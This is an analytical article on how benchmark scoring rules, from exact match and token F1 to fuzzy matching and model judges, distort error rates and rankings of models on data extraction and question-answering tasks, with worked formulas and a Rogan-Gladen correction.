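Suppose that the answer key is right and every output is valid. The error rate that an evaluation reports then depends on four shares:

- *e*, the model's content-error rate, is the share of its values that are really wrong.
- *v* is the share of its correct values that are faithful variants.
- *r* is the share of faithful variants that the scorer rejects.
- *a* is the share of content errors that the scorer accepts.

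The scorer catches 1 − *a* of the content errors. Among the correct values, whose share is 1 − *e*, it wrongly rejects *vr*. Adding the two gives:

observed error rate = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)vr

Exact match rejects every variant and accepts no content errors, so *r* is 1 and *a* is 0. The table applies the formula to two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Content-error rate (e) | 4% | 8% |
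| Correct values that are faithful variants (v) | 15% | 5% |
| Observed error under exact match (a = 0, r = 1) | 18.4% | 12.6% |
| Observed error under a looser scorer (a = 0.6, r = 0.2) | 4.5% | 4.1% |

B has almost a third fewer errors than A under exact match, but twice as many content errors. A's 18.4% error rate consists of 4 percentage points of content errors and 14.4 of rewordings.

The looser scorer rejects far fewer variants but misses most of the errors, and B still comes out slightly ahead. A's observed rate of 4.5% looks accurate only because the scorer misses 2.4 points of A's errors and adds 2.9 points of rejected variants, which nearly cancel out. For B, it misses 4.8 points and adds 0.9. An evaluator who checked only A's total would probably trust the scorer.

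The order comes out right only if the difference in detected errors is larger than the difference in rejected variants:

(e_B − e_A)(1 − a) > r[(1 − e_A)v_A − (1 − e_B)v_B]

With these numbers, that means 0.04(1 − a) > 0.098r. A scorer that catches every content error can reject up to about 41% of variants and still rank A first, but one that misses 60% of the errors can reject only about 16%. Making a scorer more lenient therefore doesn't necessarily make its rankings more reliable, because it may also miss more of the errors that separate the models.

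The scoring method doesn't change the ranking if *v*, *a* and *r* are the same for every model and *a* + *vr* is below 1. The observed rate is then *vr* + *e*(1 − *a* − *vr*), which rises with *e*. The differences between models still shrink. If *v* is 10% for both models, the looser scorer reduces a one-point difference in content errors to 0.38 points, which could easily be lost in the noise of a small test.

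A gap in *e* also preserves the order if it is large compared with the gap in *v*. In this example, A would rank first under exact match only if B's content-error rate were above 14.1%, more than three and a half times A's. On product listings, Dwivedi and Soni's two models ranked in the same order under both rules, though the gap between them fell from 0.017 to 0.005.

The scorer's error rates can also vary by model. A fuzzy matcher accepts more errors from a model that gets a digit wrong than from one that copies the wrong field, so the first model scores higher for the same number of errors.

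Metrics that require a whole record to be right magnify the effect of rewording. If each record has ten fields and the fields fail independently, exact match would count 13% of A's records and 26% of B's as perfect, while scoring by content would count 66% and 43%.

### Rankings in the SOB text test

SOB reports both exact match and token F1 for the same outputs, so readers can see how the ranking of its 21 models depends on the scoring method. The table shows six of these models on the text records. The last column divides the exact-match score by the share of valid outputs, which removes the effect of the zeros that SOB gives to every value in an invalid record.

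| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | Valid outputs | Exact match ÷ valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.830 (1st) | 0.884 (2nd) | 0.972 | 0.854 (1st) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.825 (3rd) | 0.887 (1st) | 0.999 | 0.826 (joint 8th) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.800 (10th) | 0.851 (14th) | 0.951 | 0.841 (5th) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.798 (joint 11th) | 0.855 (joint 12th) | 0.945 | 0.844 (3rd) |
| GPT-5 | 0.795 (13th) | 0.878 (4th) | 0.988 | 0.805 (14th) |
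| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.693 (21st) | 0.752 (21st) | 0.858 | 0.808 (13th) |

GPT-5 is 13th by exact match and 4th by token F1. It gains 0.083 from partial credit, more than any other model. On Perfect Response, which requires the whole output to equal the key, it is 16th. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, by contrast, is 4th on Perfect Response and 14th by token F1.

GPT-5's rise under partial credit would show that exact match undervalues it only if the credit went to faithful variants rather than content errors. Singh and colleagues have released the model outputs, so someone could check this by reading a sample of GPT-5's failures.

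Some of GPT-5's rise is also due to structure, because invalid outputs lose credit under both rules and GPT-5 has few of them. If token F1 is also divided by the share of valid outputs, GPT-5 ranks about ninth instead of fourth.

The two Gemini models gain the least from partial credit, 0.051 and 0.052. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted reference values for the text records, so Gemini models may be more likely to match their wording. But the small gains are only weak evidence of this, because Qwen3.5-35B and GLM-4.7 gain almost as little.

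Changes in rank also exaggerate the changes in score. The top 13 models by exact match are within 0.035 of each other, so a small change in score can move a model several places. The same three models lead under both rules, though in a different order, and the last four places don't change. Scores are further apart at the bottom, so small changes are less likely to alter the order there.

### Dividing out the invalid outputs

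GPT-OSS-20B ranks last by exact match, but when its outputs are valid, its values match the key about as often as GPT-5's, with a score of about 0.81. This matters to a developer who can repair invalid outputs or ask the model to try again.

That conclusion assumes that the records with invalid outputs were no harder than the rest. If GPT-OSS-20B would have been only half as accurate on them, its accuracy over all records would be about 0.75, well below GPT-5's. The released data allows a fairer comparison that uses only the records for which both models gave valid outputs.

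Dividing each score by the model's share of valid outputs also changes the winner on SOB's image records. Gemma-4-31B leads there with 0.672, ahead of GLM-4.7 at 0.575. Singh and colleagues cite its rise from 11th on text to first on images as evidence that models' abilities differ between sources. But 99.5% of its image outputs were valid, compared with 84.9% for GLM-4.7 and 78.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On valid outputs alone, Gemma-4-31B scores 0.675 and falls to fourth, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.711), GLM-4.7 (0.677) and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It therefore leads because it produces usable JSON more often, not because a higher share of the values in that JSON match.

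The caveat about easier records applies more strongly to images. More than a fifth of Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs were invalid, and the test had only 209 records. All outputs were limited to 2,048 tokens. If some failures were long tables that hit this limit, the score of 0.711 describes performance on shorter and probably easier records.

### Detail and the type of field

A matching rule can affect some fields much more than others. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, tested five models on 52 papers from five disciplines. A model judge compared each extracted item with the key and labelled it exact, over-detailed, less detailed or not a match. The strict score accepts only exact matches. The medium score adds over-detailed answers, and the lenient score adds less detailed ones too. These are the average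 F1 scores, out of 100:

| What the models extracted | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact about a study, such as its sample size | 53.4 | 65.5 | 78.2 |
| A study's population with its sample size, location or both | 20.7 | 42.7 | 71.3 |
| One kind of analytical detail, such as the variables | 56.1 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| Variables linked to units, methods or results | 35.8 | 42.5 | 47.2 |

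The models score lower on describing populations than on linking variables when scoring is strict, but much higher when it is lenient. A developer deciding which task needs more work would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same outputs.

The rise from 20.7 to 71.3 comes mainly from the other two scores relaxing how closely an answer's level of detail must match the key, not from differences in format. Tan and colleagues introduced the judge so that "USA" could match "United States", and the strict score should already accept such pairs. The lenient score also accepts "children" when the key has "children aged 5–18 years", even though the age range is lost. Over-detailed answers may include fabricated qualifiers. The lenient score is therefore not simply a corrected version of the strict one.

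Population scores are probably so sensitive to the scoring rule because people can describe populations at many levels of detail, and because one mismatched field makes the whole combination fail. Scores did not change on questions with a single exact answer. When the models calculated a figure such as the median sample size across a group of papers, they were right 39% of the time under all three rules.

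The three scores are averages over the five models, so they can't be used to tell whether any model would overtake another. The results for individual models, which use the medium rule, suggest how one could. When each model received all the papers from a discipline at once, GPT-5.4 scored higher than Gemma 4 on populations (45.7 to 33.6) but lower on linked variables (44.7 to 51.1). Their overall ranking would depend on how many fields of each kind the test contained and how much detail the rule required.

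### A study that found large shifts

The most direct evidence on rankings comes from question answering, a related task in which the model usually gives one answer instead of filling in a record. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open-weight models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 sets of questions. The prompt told each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. A pattern-based scorer looked for those words and compared what followed with the reference answer. A large model judged the same responses by meaning, and its labels agreed with human ones in 97.5% of 3,212 checks.

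The next table shows, in percentage points, how pattern-based scoring changed the measured accuracy of five models compared with the judge's labels. It separates answers the program could not find from those it found but compared incorrectly. The rank changes for multiple choice and mathematics are averages over several sets of questions.

| Model and task | Change in accuracy | Answer not found | Comparison | Change in rank |
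|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Phi-4 14B, SQuAD-v2 | −45.5 | 0.0 | −45.5 | down 18 |
| LFM-2 1.2B, SQuAD-v2 | −13.2 | 0.0 | −13.1 | up 13 |

Llama-3 70B often left out the required words, so the scorer could not find its answer. Qwen-3 32B nearly always included them, but the text after them often did not match the reference letter, perhaps because the model wrote more than the letter. Both strong models lost more than 20 points because of how they presented their answers.

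SQuAD-v2 is closer to extraction, because the model has to copy its answer from a passage. Even a score based on word overlap lowered every model's measured accuracy there, by 10.3 to 45.5 points. LFM-2 1.2B rose 13 places in the ranking because its accuracy fell less than its competitors' did.

Weak models also have fewer correct answers to lose under strict scoring. On SQuAD-v2, the smallest Qwen-3 model lost 11.1 points and the largest lost 35.1. In the formula, rejected variants make up (1 − *e*)*vr* of all values, which is a small share when most answers are wrong. Strict scoring can therefore make a weak model look closer to a strong one than it is, even if both reword equally often.

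Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose replacing the pattern-based scorer with a small model trained to judge answers. On the four sets of questions about passages, the model's verdicts agreed with the labels 89.2% of the time, against 73.0% for the pattern-based scorer. Using the model only when the pattern search found no answer raised agreement to just 75.2%, because most of the pattern-based scorer's mistakes came from comparing answers it had found. An evaluator who fixes only unreadable outputs could therefore leave most of the scoring mistakes uncorrected.

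### A study that found small ones

Visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image, gave a different result. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 37,000 answers that the official scoring rules of six benchmarks had marked wrong. For example, a model read the name on an aircraft as "Air France", but the key had "Airfrance". A model judge reviewed all the answers using only the text. People then checked 570 of its verdicts and found that 97.6% of the answers it had accepted were acceptable.

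On ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, the judge accepted 28% to 48% of the four open-weight models' official errors:

| Model | Official accuracy | Errors accepted on review | Corrected accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 84.3% | 47.7% | 91.8% | +7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 75.8% | 40.8% | 85.6% | +9.9 |
| Gemma3 | 71.6% | 38.1% | 82.4% | +10.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 70.2% | 28.5% | 78.7% | +8.5 |

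The models' ranking did not change. InternVL3 had the largest share of errors that turned out to be harmless, but it gained the least because it had the fewest errors to review. Whether a ranking changes depends on how many points each model gains, so the share of harmless errors is a poor guide.

Correction changed the order of the four models on only two of the six benchmarks, TextVQA and DocVQA, and on each, one pair of neighbours swapped places. On DocVQA, which uses scanned documents, Llama-3.2 gained 2.9 points and passed InternVL3, which gained 1.4.

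On ST-VQA, the corrections to models' scores differ by up to 3.3 points, while the smallest gap between neighbouring models is 1.4 points. This is a better reason to doubt the ranking than the one Ye and colleagues give, which is that the average correction, 9.2 points, is much larger than that gap. The large average is a good reason not to read the official score as the share of correct answers, but correcting every model's score by exactly 9.2 points would leave the ranking unchanged.

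The audit, like Zhang's check of disputed answers about long PDFs, covered only answers that had already been marked wrong, so it could only raise scores. A model that benefited from lenient matching would have kept that advantage.

### Why the two studies differ

The main difference is how much the unfair losses varied between models, by 3.3 points on ST-VQA but by about 35 on SQuAD-v2. The four open-weight models in the visual study have 7 to 12 billion parameters and were all told to answer with a single word or phrase, which left little room for different answering styles. The 36 models in the other study come from 11 families, vary greatly in size, and could write out their reasoning before the final answer.

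The number of models compared also limits how far a model's rank can change. A model can't fall 18 places in a group of four, but in a group of 36 with many similar scores, a difference of a few points can move it past several others.

SOB falls between the two. Partial credit raises each model's score by 5.1 to 8.3 points, a spread close to that on ST-VQA, but GPT-5 moves nine places because so many models have similar scores. Extraction usually gives models less freedom than open questions do, since the schema fixes the fields and their types. Free-text fields still allow many wordings, so the risk that the scoring method changes the ranking depends partly on how many free-text fields the schema has.

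The visual study supports this. Of the answers officially marked wrong, the judge accepted 36% on text-reading questions and 39% on questions with multi-part answers, but only about 21% on numbers and identifiers. On a set of chart questions with mostly numerical answers, correction raised the scores of the four open-weight models by at most half a point each.

### When a lenient rule favours one model

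A scorer can also apply different standards to different models without anyone intending it. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened on its multiple-choice leaderboard, where many questions come from Taiwan's national examinations. Models were instructed to put the final letter inside a box command. If a response had no box, the scorer searched the text for something that looked like an answer.

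The fallback search was meant to be fair to models that gave the correct answer in the wrong format. In practice, it scored those models more leniently than models that followed the format. One model that used the box on 6% of examination questions ranked two places above another that used it on 95%. When Huang and colleagues removed the fallback, 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 49 of them by more than ten points. The median change was a loss of 2.4 points.

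An extraction benchmark could make the same mistake by using a model judge or fuzzy matching only for outputs that fail to parse. A model would then get credit for approximate values only when its JSON was broken. A fair scorer recovers the values from every output it can, then scores them all by the same rule.

An example in the prompt had an even larger effect, because it used a traditional Chinese numbering character where the questions had the letters A to D. Mistral-Large-675B copied this style throughout its answers and came last, with 58.2%. After Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompt, it scored 83.9% and came first among the models tested at the time. The same fault affected only 17 of Qwen3.8-27B's 60,389 responses. An average correction applied to both models would therefore have been much too small for Mistral and too large for Qwen.

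Strict scoring can also hide why a model scores poorly. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model adapted for Taiwan, scores 16.5% on the examination questions when only boxed answers count and 47.9% when the fallback reads the rest. The leaderboard now ranks models by the strict score but shows the lenient one beside it, so readers can see that this model's main problem is the format.

These two figures also allow a rough check on dividing by the share of valid outputs. The model used the box in 32.2% of its responses, so the division gives 16.5 ÷ 32.2, or 51%, about three points above the lenient score. On the benchmark's questions about everyday life in Taiwan, the division gives 58%, against a lenient score of 55.4%. The lenient scores aren't exact either, because the fallback can misread an answer. But the division gives a higher figure both times, which would happen if the model used the box more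 often on questions that were easier for it. If the same is true of GPT-OSS-20B, its real accuracy is somewhat below 0.81.

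## How is a scorer tested, and what should a report contain?

The Taiwan leaderboard's makers found the fault in their fallback search only after publishing scores that depended on it. Evaluators can look for such faults earlier by testing the scorer on outputs whose quality they already know. They take a correct output, change one thing and score it again. The score should fall if the change alters the meaning and stay the same if it alters only the form.

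Doulcet and colleagues built ParseBench-2 around tests of this kind. Their severity policy assigns each possible change to one of the levels described earlier, with a target for the score:

| Level | Example | Required drop, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A wrong amount | At least 10 |
| Major | A missing value whose caption is still there | At least 5 |
| Minor | A typo | 1 to 25 |
| Benign | The same fields laid out as a table | None |

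Each test makes one change to the correct output for one page. If $4,200 on a form becomes $4,700, the score must fall by ten points or more. If the same field and value appear in a two-column table instead, the score must not change. The policy covers 240 kinds of error and 90 benign variations. Doulcet and colleagues applied most of them to 100 pages for each of five kinds of content, which gave 16,059 graded tests. They used many pages because the same error can lower the score a lot on a short page and barely at all on a long one.

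Coding agents then revised the scoring rules to bring the drops closer to the targets, and people reviewed each revision. In one test, a stray decimal point changes a whole number in a table, such as 35 to 3.5. The scorer treated some of these changes as rewording and deducted too few points. After a revision, the number of tables that lost the required ten points rose from 25 of 45 (56%) to 44 of 45 (98%).

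An evaluator could test an extraction scorer in the same way, using the answer key as the correct output. The key must get full marks when scored against itself, a check that Doulcet and colleagues ran on every page. If the evaluator then edits the output, the scorer must mark the field wrong when "15 to 35 years" becomes "25 to 35", but still accept "First of December" in place of "December 1st".

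### Scoring the scorer

Doulcet and colleagues combine the test results into one figure:

policy compliance = 100 × [1 − (0.5 × critical + 0.3 × major + 0.2 × minor + benign)]

Each term in the inner brackets is the share of tests at that level that missed their target. For benign variations, a drop of half a point or more counts as a miss. Benign variations have the same weight as the three error levels combined, so a scorer can't do well by penalising every difference.

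Two extreme scorers show the effect of these weights. One that gave every page 100 would miss every error target and meet every benign one, so its compliance would be 0. Whole-page exact match, which gives 0 for any difference, would meet the critical and major targets but break the 25-point limit on minor errors and fail every benign test. Its compliance would be 100 × (1 − 0.2 − 1), or −20, so by this measure it is worse than giving every page 100. Someone who stores product codes might reasonably choose other weights.

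These are the results for the five kinds of content:

| Content | ParseBench-2 | Earlier ParseBench | Best other metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.5 | 25.3 | 29.5 |
| Formatting | 86.6 | −15.5 | −4.7 |
| Tables | 87.8 | −9.7 | 58.2 |
| Charts | 86.1 | 26.6 | 30.6 |
| Forms | 97.2 | not tested | 37.4 |

The new scorer penalised at most 3.4% of benign variations in any suite. On tables it penalised none, while the earlier ParseBench metric penalised 80%. Of the five suites, forms are the closest to data extraction. The best alternative scorer for forms, an exact match on each field, penalised dropped thousands separators and reformatted dates, and deducted too little for a misread digit.

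The comparison favors ParseBench-2, because Doulcet and colleagues tuned its rules on the same tests they report. The other metrics had no such tuning, and their designers had other priorities. Testing on new pages with new kinds of error would give a fairer figure. The results show that a rule-based scorer can follow a detailed policy in nearly every case its makers test, which none of the older metrics came close to doing.

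### One wrong number on a long page

An average over many cells can hide a serious error. A table of 459 cells with ten wrong numbers scores 98.7 on the earlier ParseBench metric. Similarly, in an extraction from a filing with 369 fields, a wrong loan amount lowers the share of correct fields by only 0.27 percentage points.

ParseBench-2 therefore calculates two scores and reports the lower one. The first measures how much of the content the parser recovered. The second is a cap, which starts at 100 and loses ten points for a critical error, five for a major one and one for a minor one. Minor errors together can take off no more than 15. The first error at each level always costs the full amount, so a single wrong number limits the page to 90 however long it is. On long pages, later errors count for less:

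effective errors = 1 + (errors − 1) × K ÷ N

N is the number of cells in the table and K is 80. If N is below 80, every error counts in full. Ten wrong numbers in 459 cells, each in a different column, count as 1 + 9 × 80 ÷ 459, or about 2.6 errors. The cap is then about 74 instead of 98.7.

In the tests, removing the cap lowers compliance from 87.8 to 50.0 on tables and from 97.2 to 20.4 on forms. But the capped score still combines different faults, so a score of 90 can mean either one wrong number or two missing ones. Doulcet and colleagues record the errors separately from the penalties, so users can apply their own penalties without running the parsers again.

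### A table that kept every number and scored zero

Testing a scorer with controlled changes covers only the changes that somebody thought of. Reducto's *Introducing BenchBench* describes a case that ParseBench-2 handles badly. The page has a regression table, which normally puts the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, in the row below each estimated effect. ParseBench-2 gave a score of zero to a parser that kept every number but put each standard error in the same cell as its estimate.

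The score is probably zero because the scorer compares cells and gives no credit for a value if any digit differs. A cell with "0.52 (0.11)" would then fail to match "0.52", and the same would happen in every row. Zero is much too low, whether a person or a program uses the table. A reader would lose nothing, because many journals print the two numbers side by side. A program that expects one number per cell would fail, but a few lines of code could split the two numbers.

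The policy tests would not expose this fault. ParseBench-2 classes merging two rows as a major error, and the tests require a major error to lower the score by at least five points but set no maximum. A drop of 100 points therefore passes. An upper limit, like the one for minor errors, would catch scores that fall too far.

Reducto chose the example, and one table can't establish how often such zeros occur. Reducto and LlamaIndex both sell parsers. LlamaIndex's product ranks first on ParseBench-2 with 90.1, ahead of the highest-scoring general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, with 85.7. Reducto's product wins most comparisons under a judge that Reducto wrote, as the company acknowledges. Each company has an interest in the method under which its product wins, so their criticisms of each other are more useful than their rankings.

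### Testing a model judge

Reducto prefers a model judge to rules. Its judge, PAIR, receives an image of the page and the parsers' outputs with the company names hidden. It lists the errors in each output, then scores each one from 1 to 10. An outside team checked PAIR against people on 300 pairs of outputs, with at least three ratings for each pair. When both picked a winner, PAIR and the people chose the same output 84% of the time. Two outputs that differ only in format should tie, so the 84% excludes the cases that would best show whether PAIR accepts faithful reformatting.

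Doulcet and colleagues tested those cases, using PAIR's prompt with Claude Haiku 5.5. The judge usually preferred a correct output to one with an error. But it often preferred one of two outputs that differed only by a benign variation, and when both outputs had errors, it preferred the one with the more severe error 29% of the time. The 29% is rough because they used one page per kind of error and one verdict per comparison. They also ranked severity by their own policy, which others might not share. Haiku 5.5 is one of the cheapest models in their study, and a stronger judge might have done better.

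The choice of judge model matters. Reducto repeated its parser comparison with three other judges. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each picked the same winner as the main judge in all 24 cases, but Gemini 4 Argon agreed in only 15. Replacing the detailed instructions with a one-line prompt changed the winner in just two cases. A report that relies on a judge should therefore name the exact model and include results from another one.

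Evaluators can also test a judge on single outputs. In *The false positive problem*, published by Reducto, Billa, Hu and Agarwal (2026) rendered 538 HTML tables as images. Each image matches its HTML by construction, so any error a judge reports is a false alarm. They then planted one error in a copy of each table. GPT-5.6 Sol's false alarm rate was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Luna raised relatively few false alarms, but partly because it missed many of the planted errors. One table's image contains the misspelling "Pre-Primany", and five of the seven judges rejected the matching HTML because they read the word as "Pre-Primary". A judge that corrects typos like this could also overlook a misspelled name in an extracted record.

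Billa and colleagues rightly recommend reporting false alarms and missed errors together, because a judge can do well on one at the expense of the other. Their clean tables match the images exactly, though, so the test measures how often a judge reports a nonexistent error, but not how often it rejects a harmless rewording. They also suggest asking which of two outputs is better, because that is easier to judge correctly. This is doubtful for faithful variants because of the trouble with ties, and such comparisons don't give an error rate.

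### Severity depends on the use

A severity level is a judgment about what a user will do with the data, not a measurement. Doulcet and colleagues left 24 kinds of error out of the grading because the right level depends on the application. Even among the graded ones, their policy treats the same change differently in different places:

| Change | Stricter level | More lenient level |
|---|---|---|
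| One letter wrong in a name | Critical in text | Minor in forms |
| Rows and columns exchanged | Critical in tables | Benign in charts |
| Thousands separators dropped | Minor in text and tables | Benign in forms |
| Date written in another style | Minor in text | Benign in forms |

Some of these differences are sensible. A program that reads a table row by row will go wrong if the rows and columns are swapped, while chart data has no fixed layout. (The description of the table scorer calls this change major, although the policy lists it as critical.) The rule on names is harder to defend. Writing "Soransen" for "Sorensen" lowers a form's score by less than two points, yet a wrong surname in a database can make the person impossible to find. The treatment of separators is also puzzling, though less so, because the paper's introduction says that writing 1250 for 1,250 should not lower the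 score.

The same disagreements will arise over extraction benchmarks. A missing middle initial hardly matters in a list of meeting participants but may matter a lot in a medical record. Evaluators can't settle such questions for every user, so they should publish the counts of each kind of error before any weighted score.

### What to report

The table shows how a report could present results for the two invented models from the discussion of rankings, A and B, which have content-error rates of 4% and 8%. The split between the kinds of error is also invented.

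| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Structural failure (share of all outputs) | 0% | 0% |
| Fabrication | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Altered value | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Loss | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Misplaced value | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Faithful variant | 14.4% | 4.6% |
| Identical to the reference value | 81.6% | 87.4% |

Exact match gives only the last row, which makes B look better. The full table shows that B fabricates four times as often, which matters to users worried about false data, and that A loses more, which matters to users who mainly want complete records. Users whose software needs one exact format can see A's 14.4% and plan a conversion step.

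Structural failures need their own denominator, since a broken output has no values to classify. If a program can repair the output, the evaluator can score the repaired values and still count the failure. Fabrications in fields that the source leaves blank also need a separate rate, calculated over those fields. Where one value has two faults, such as a reworded scale that has lost its labels, the evaluator should count it under both faults, note the overlap in the report, and count the value only once in the total for content errors.

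No current scorer can fill in these rows reliably on its own, so people have to read some of the outputs. For each model, the evaluator draws one random sample from the values that failed and another from the values that passed, because checking only the failures could raise the model's score but never lower it. The readers see the source, the field's definition, the reference value and the output, but not the model's name.

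The error rate in each of the two samples has to be weighted by that group's share of all the values. Suppose Model A returned 10,000 values, of which exact match rejected 1,840. The readers check 200 failures and 200 passes. They find that 157 of the failures are faithful variants, 43 are content errors and all the passes are right. The content-error rate is then 43 ÷ 200 × 18.4%, or 4.0%. Dividing 43 by the 400 values read would give 10.8%, which is too high because failures make up half of the values read but only 18.4% of the full results.

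Every rate also needs an interval. Doulcet and colleagues use a bootstrap, which draws source documents at random, with repeats, and recalculates the scores 2,000 times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. They draw whole documents because pages from the same document tend to share errors, and they use the same draws for every parser. For 7 of the 18 pairs of adjacent parsers in their ranking, the interval for the difference includes zero, so the order of those pairs could be due to chance. Each parser ran only once, so the intervals do not cover variation between runs.

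Reducto found similar fragility when it tilted pages by two to four degrees, as can happen in a careless scan. On 9 of 12 benchmarks, the typical parser's score fell by more than the gap between first and second place. The winner changed on six of them under the benchmarks' own scorers, but on only two under PAIR. This doesn't show that PAIR is more accurate, since a parser with a large lead will stay first under any scorer. Some of the changes in rank may also be justified, because a parser that misreads a tilted page has made real errors.

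### Correcting an observed error rate

Reading a fresh sample after every test is laborious. An evaluator who has already measured how often the scorer goes wrong can correct its error rate with arithmetic. Let *p* be the observed error rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that the scorer rejects, which is the product *vr* in the earlier formula. As before, *e* is the true content-error rate and *a* the share of content errors that the scorer accepts. Solving that formula for *e* gives

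e = (p − f) ÷ (1 − a − f)

For Model A under exact match, *p* is 18.4%, *f* is 15% and *a* is 0:

e = (0.184 − 0.15) ÷ (1 − 0 − 0.15) = 0.034 ÷ 0.85 = 0.04

The result is 4%, the true rate. For Model B, where *p* is 12.6% and *f* is 5%, the formula gives 0.076 ÷ 0.95, or 8%. The correction puts the two models in the right order.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In that setting, *f* is the share of healthy people who test positive and *a* is the share of sick people the test misses. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it by the same rearrangement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval. That paper corrects accuracy and the version here corrects the error rate, but the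 two are equivalent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the estimate varies from sample to sample.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, and one that is right half the time would score 60%, so a true gap of 40 points would be measured as 24.

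The formula works only if *f* and *a* suit the model and documents being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that evaluators can reuse one measurement for several models if the judge errs equally often on each. That is a poor assumption in extraction, because *f* depends on how often a model rewords. If an evaluator used the average *f* of 10% for both invented models, the corrected rates would be 9.3% for A and 2.9% for B. The wrong model would still rank first, by a wider margin than before the correction. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* likewise notes that a medical test's accuracy must be known for the given application. A value of *f* measured on product listings should not be used for discharge summaries.

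Tests by controlled change cannot supply *f* on their own either. The share of benign variations that a scorer penalises corresponds to *r*, the share of faithful variants that it rejects. To get *f*, an evaluator must also use real outputs to measure how often the model produces such variants. Planted errors give a fair value of *a* only if they resemble the errors that the model makes.

The correction also becomes unstable when the scorer is weak, because the denominator is small. The looser scorer in the earlier example accepts 60% of A's errors and rejects 3% of its correct values. With the right inputs, the formula again gives an error rate of 4%. If the evaluator estimated *f* at 2% instead of 3%, the result would be 6.5%, and at 4% it would be 1.3%. When *a* and *f* add up to 1, the denominator is zero, because the scorer rejects right and wrong values equally often and its verdicts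 carry no information. If *p* is smaller than *f*, the formula gives a negative error rate, a sign that *f* is too high for this test or that the sample was too small.

### How many outputs to read

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a full example. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of the same paper made a similar point. In a check on 164 pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers used these figures to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. To compute the intervals, they resampled the papers 10,000 times and also varied GPT-5.4's two accuracy rates at random, so that the intervals include the uncertainty from the small check. They note as a limitation that the correction assumes the same accuracy rates apply to all the pairs.

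That second source of uncertainty can dominate in extraction. Suppose an evaluator estimates Model A's *f* from a separate sample of 200 correct outputs and applies the correction to 10,000 new values. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives the 4% estimate a margin of about 5.7 points either way, so the true rate could be anything from zero to nearly 10%. More test values would hardly narrow the margin, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of *f*.

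Reading 200 of the new failures instead gives an interval about a fifth as wide for the same amount of reading. Content errors make up 21.7% of the failures, with a margin of about 5.7 points. Because only 18.4% of values failed, the margin on the content-error rate across all values is about 1.1 points, provided that the passes are right. The passes add some uncertainty, since finding no errors among 200 of them still allows an error rate of up to about 1.5%.

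The correction is therefore most useful for a large or frequently repeated test, where measuring *f* and *a* carefully once for each model is worth the effort. For a single comparison between models with low error rates, evaluators should spend their time reading failures.

Measuring rare kinds of error requires reading more failures. If Model A fabricates 0.4% of its values, a sample of 200 failures will contain about four fabrications, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9%. That is enough to distinguish A from B, whose sample would contain about 25, but not from a model that fabricates half as often as A. Absent-field tests, which a program can score, can narrow the range for one kind of fabrication.
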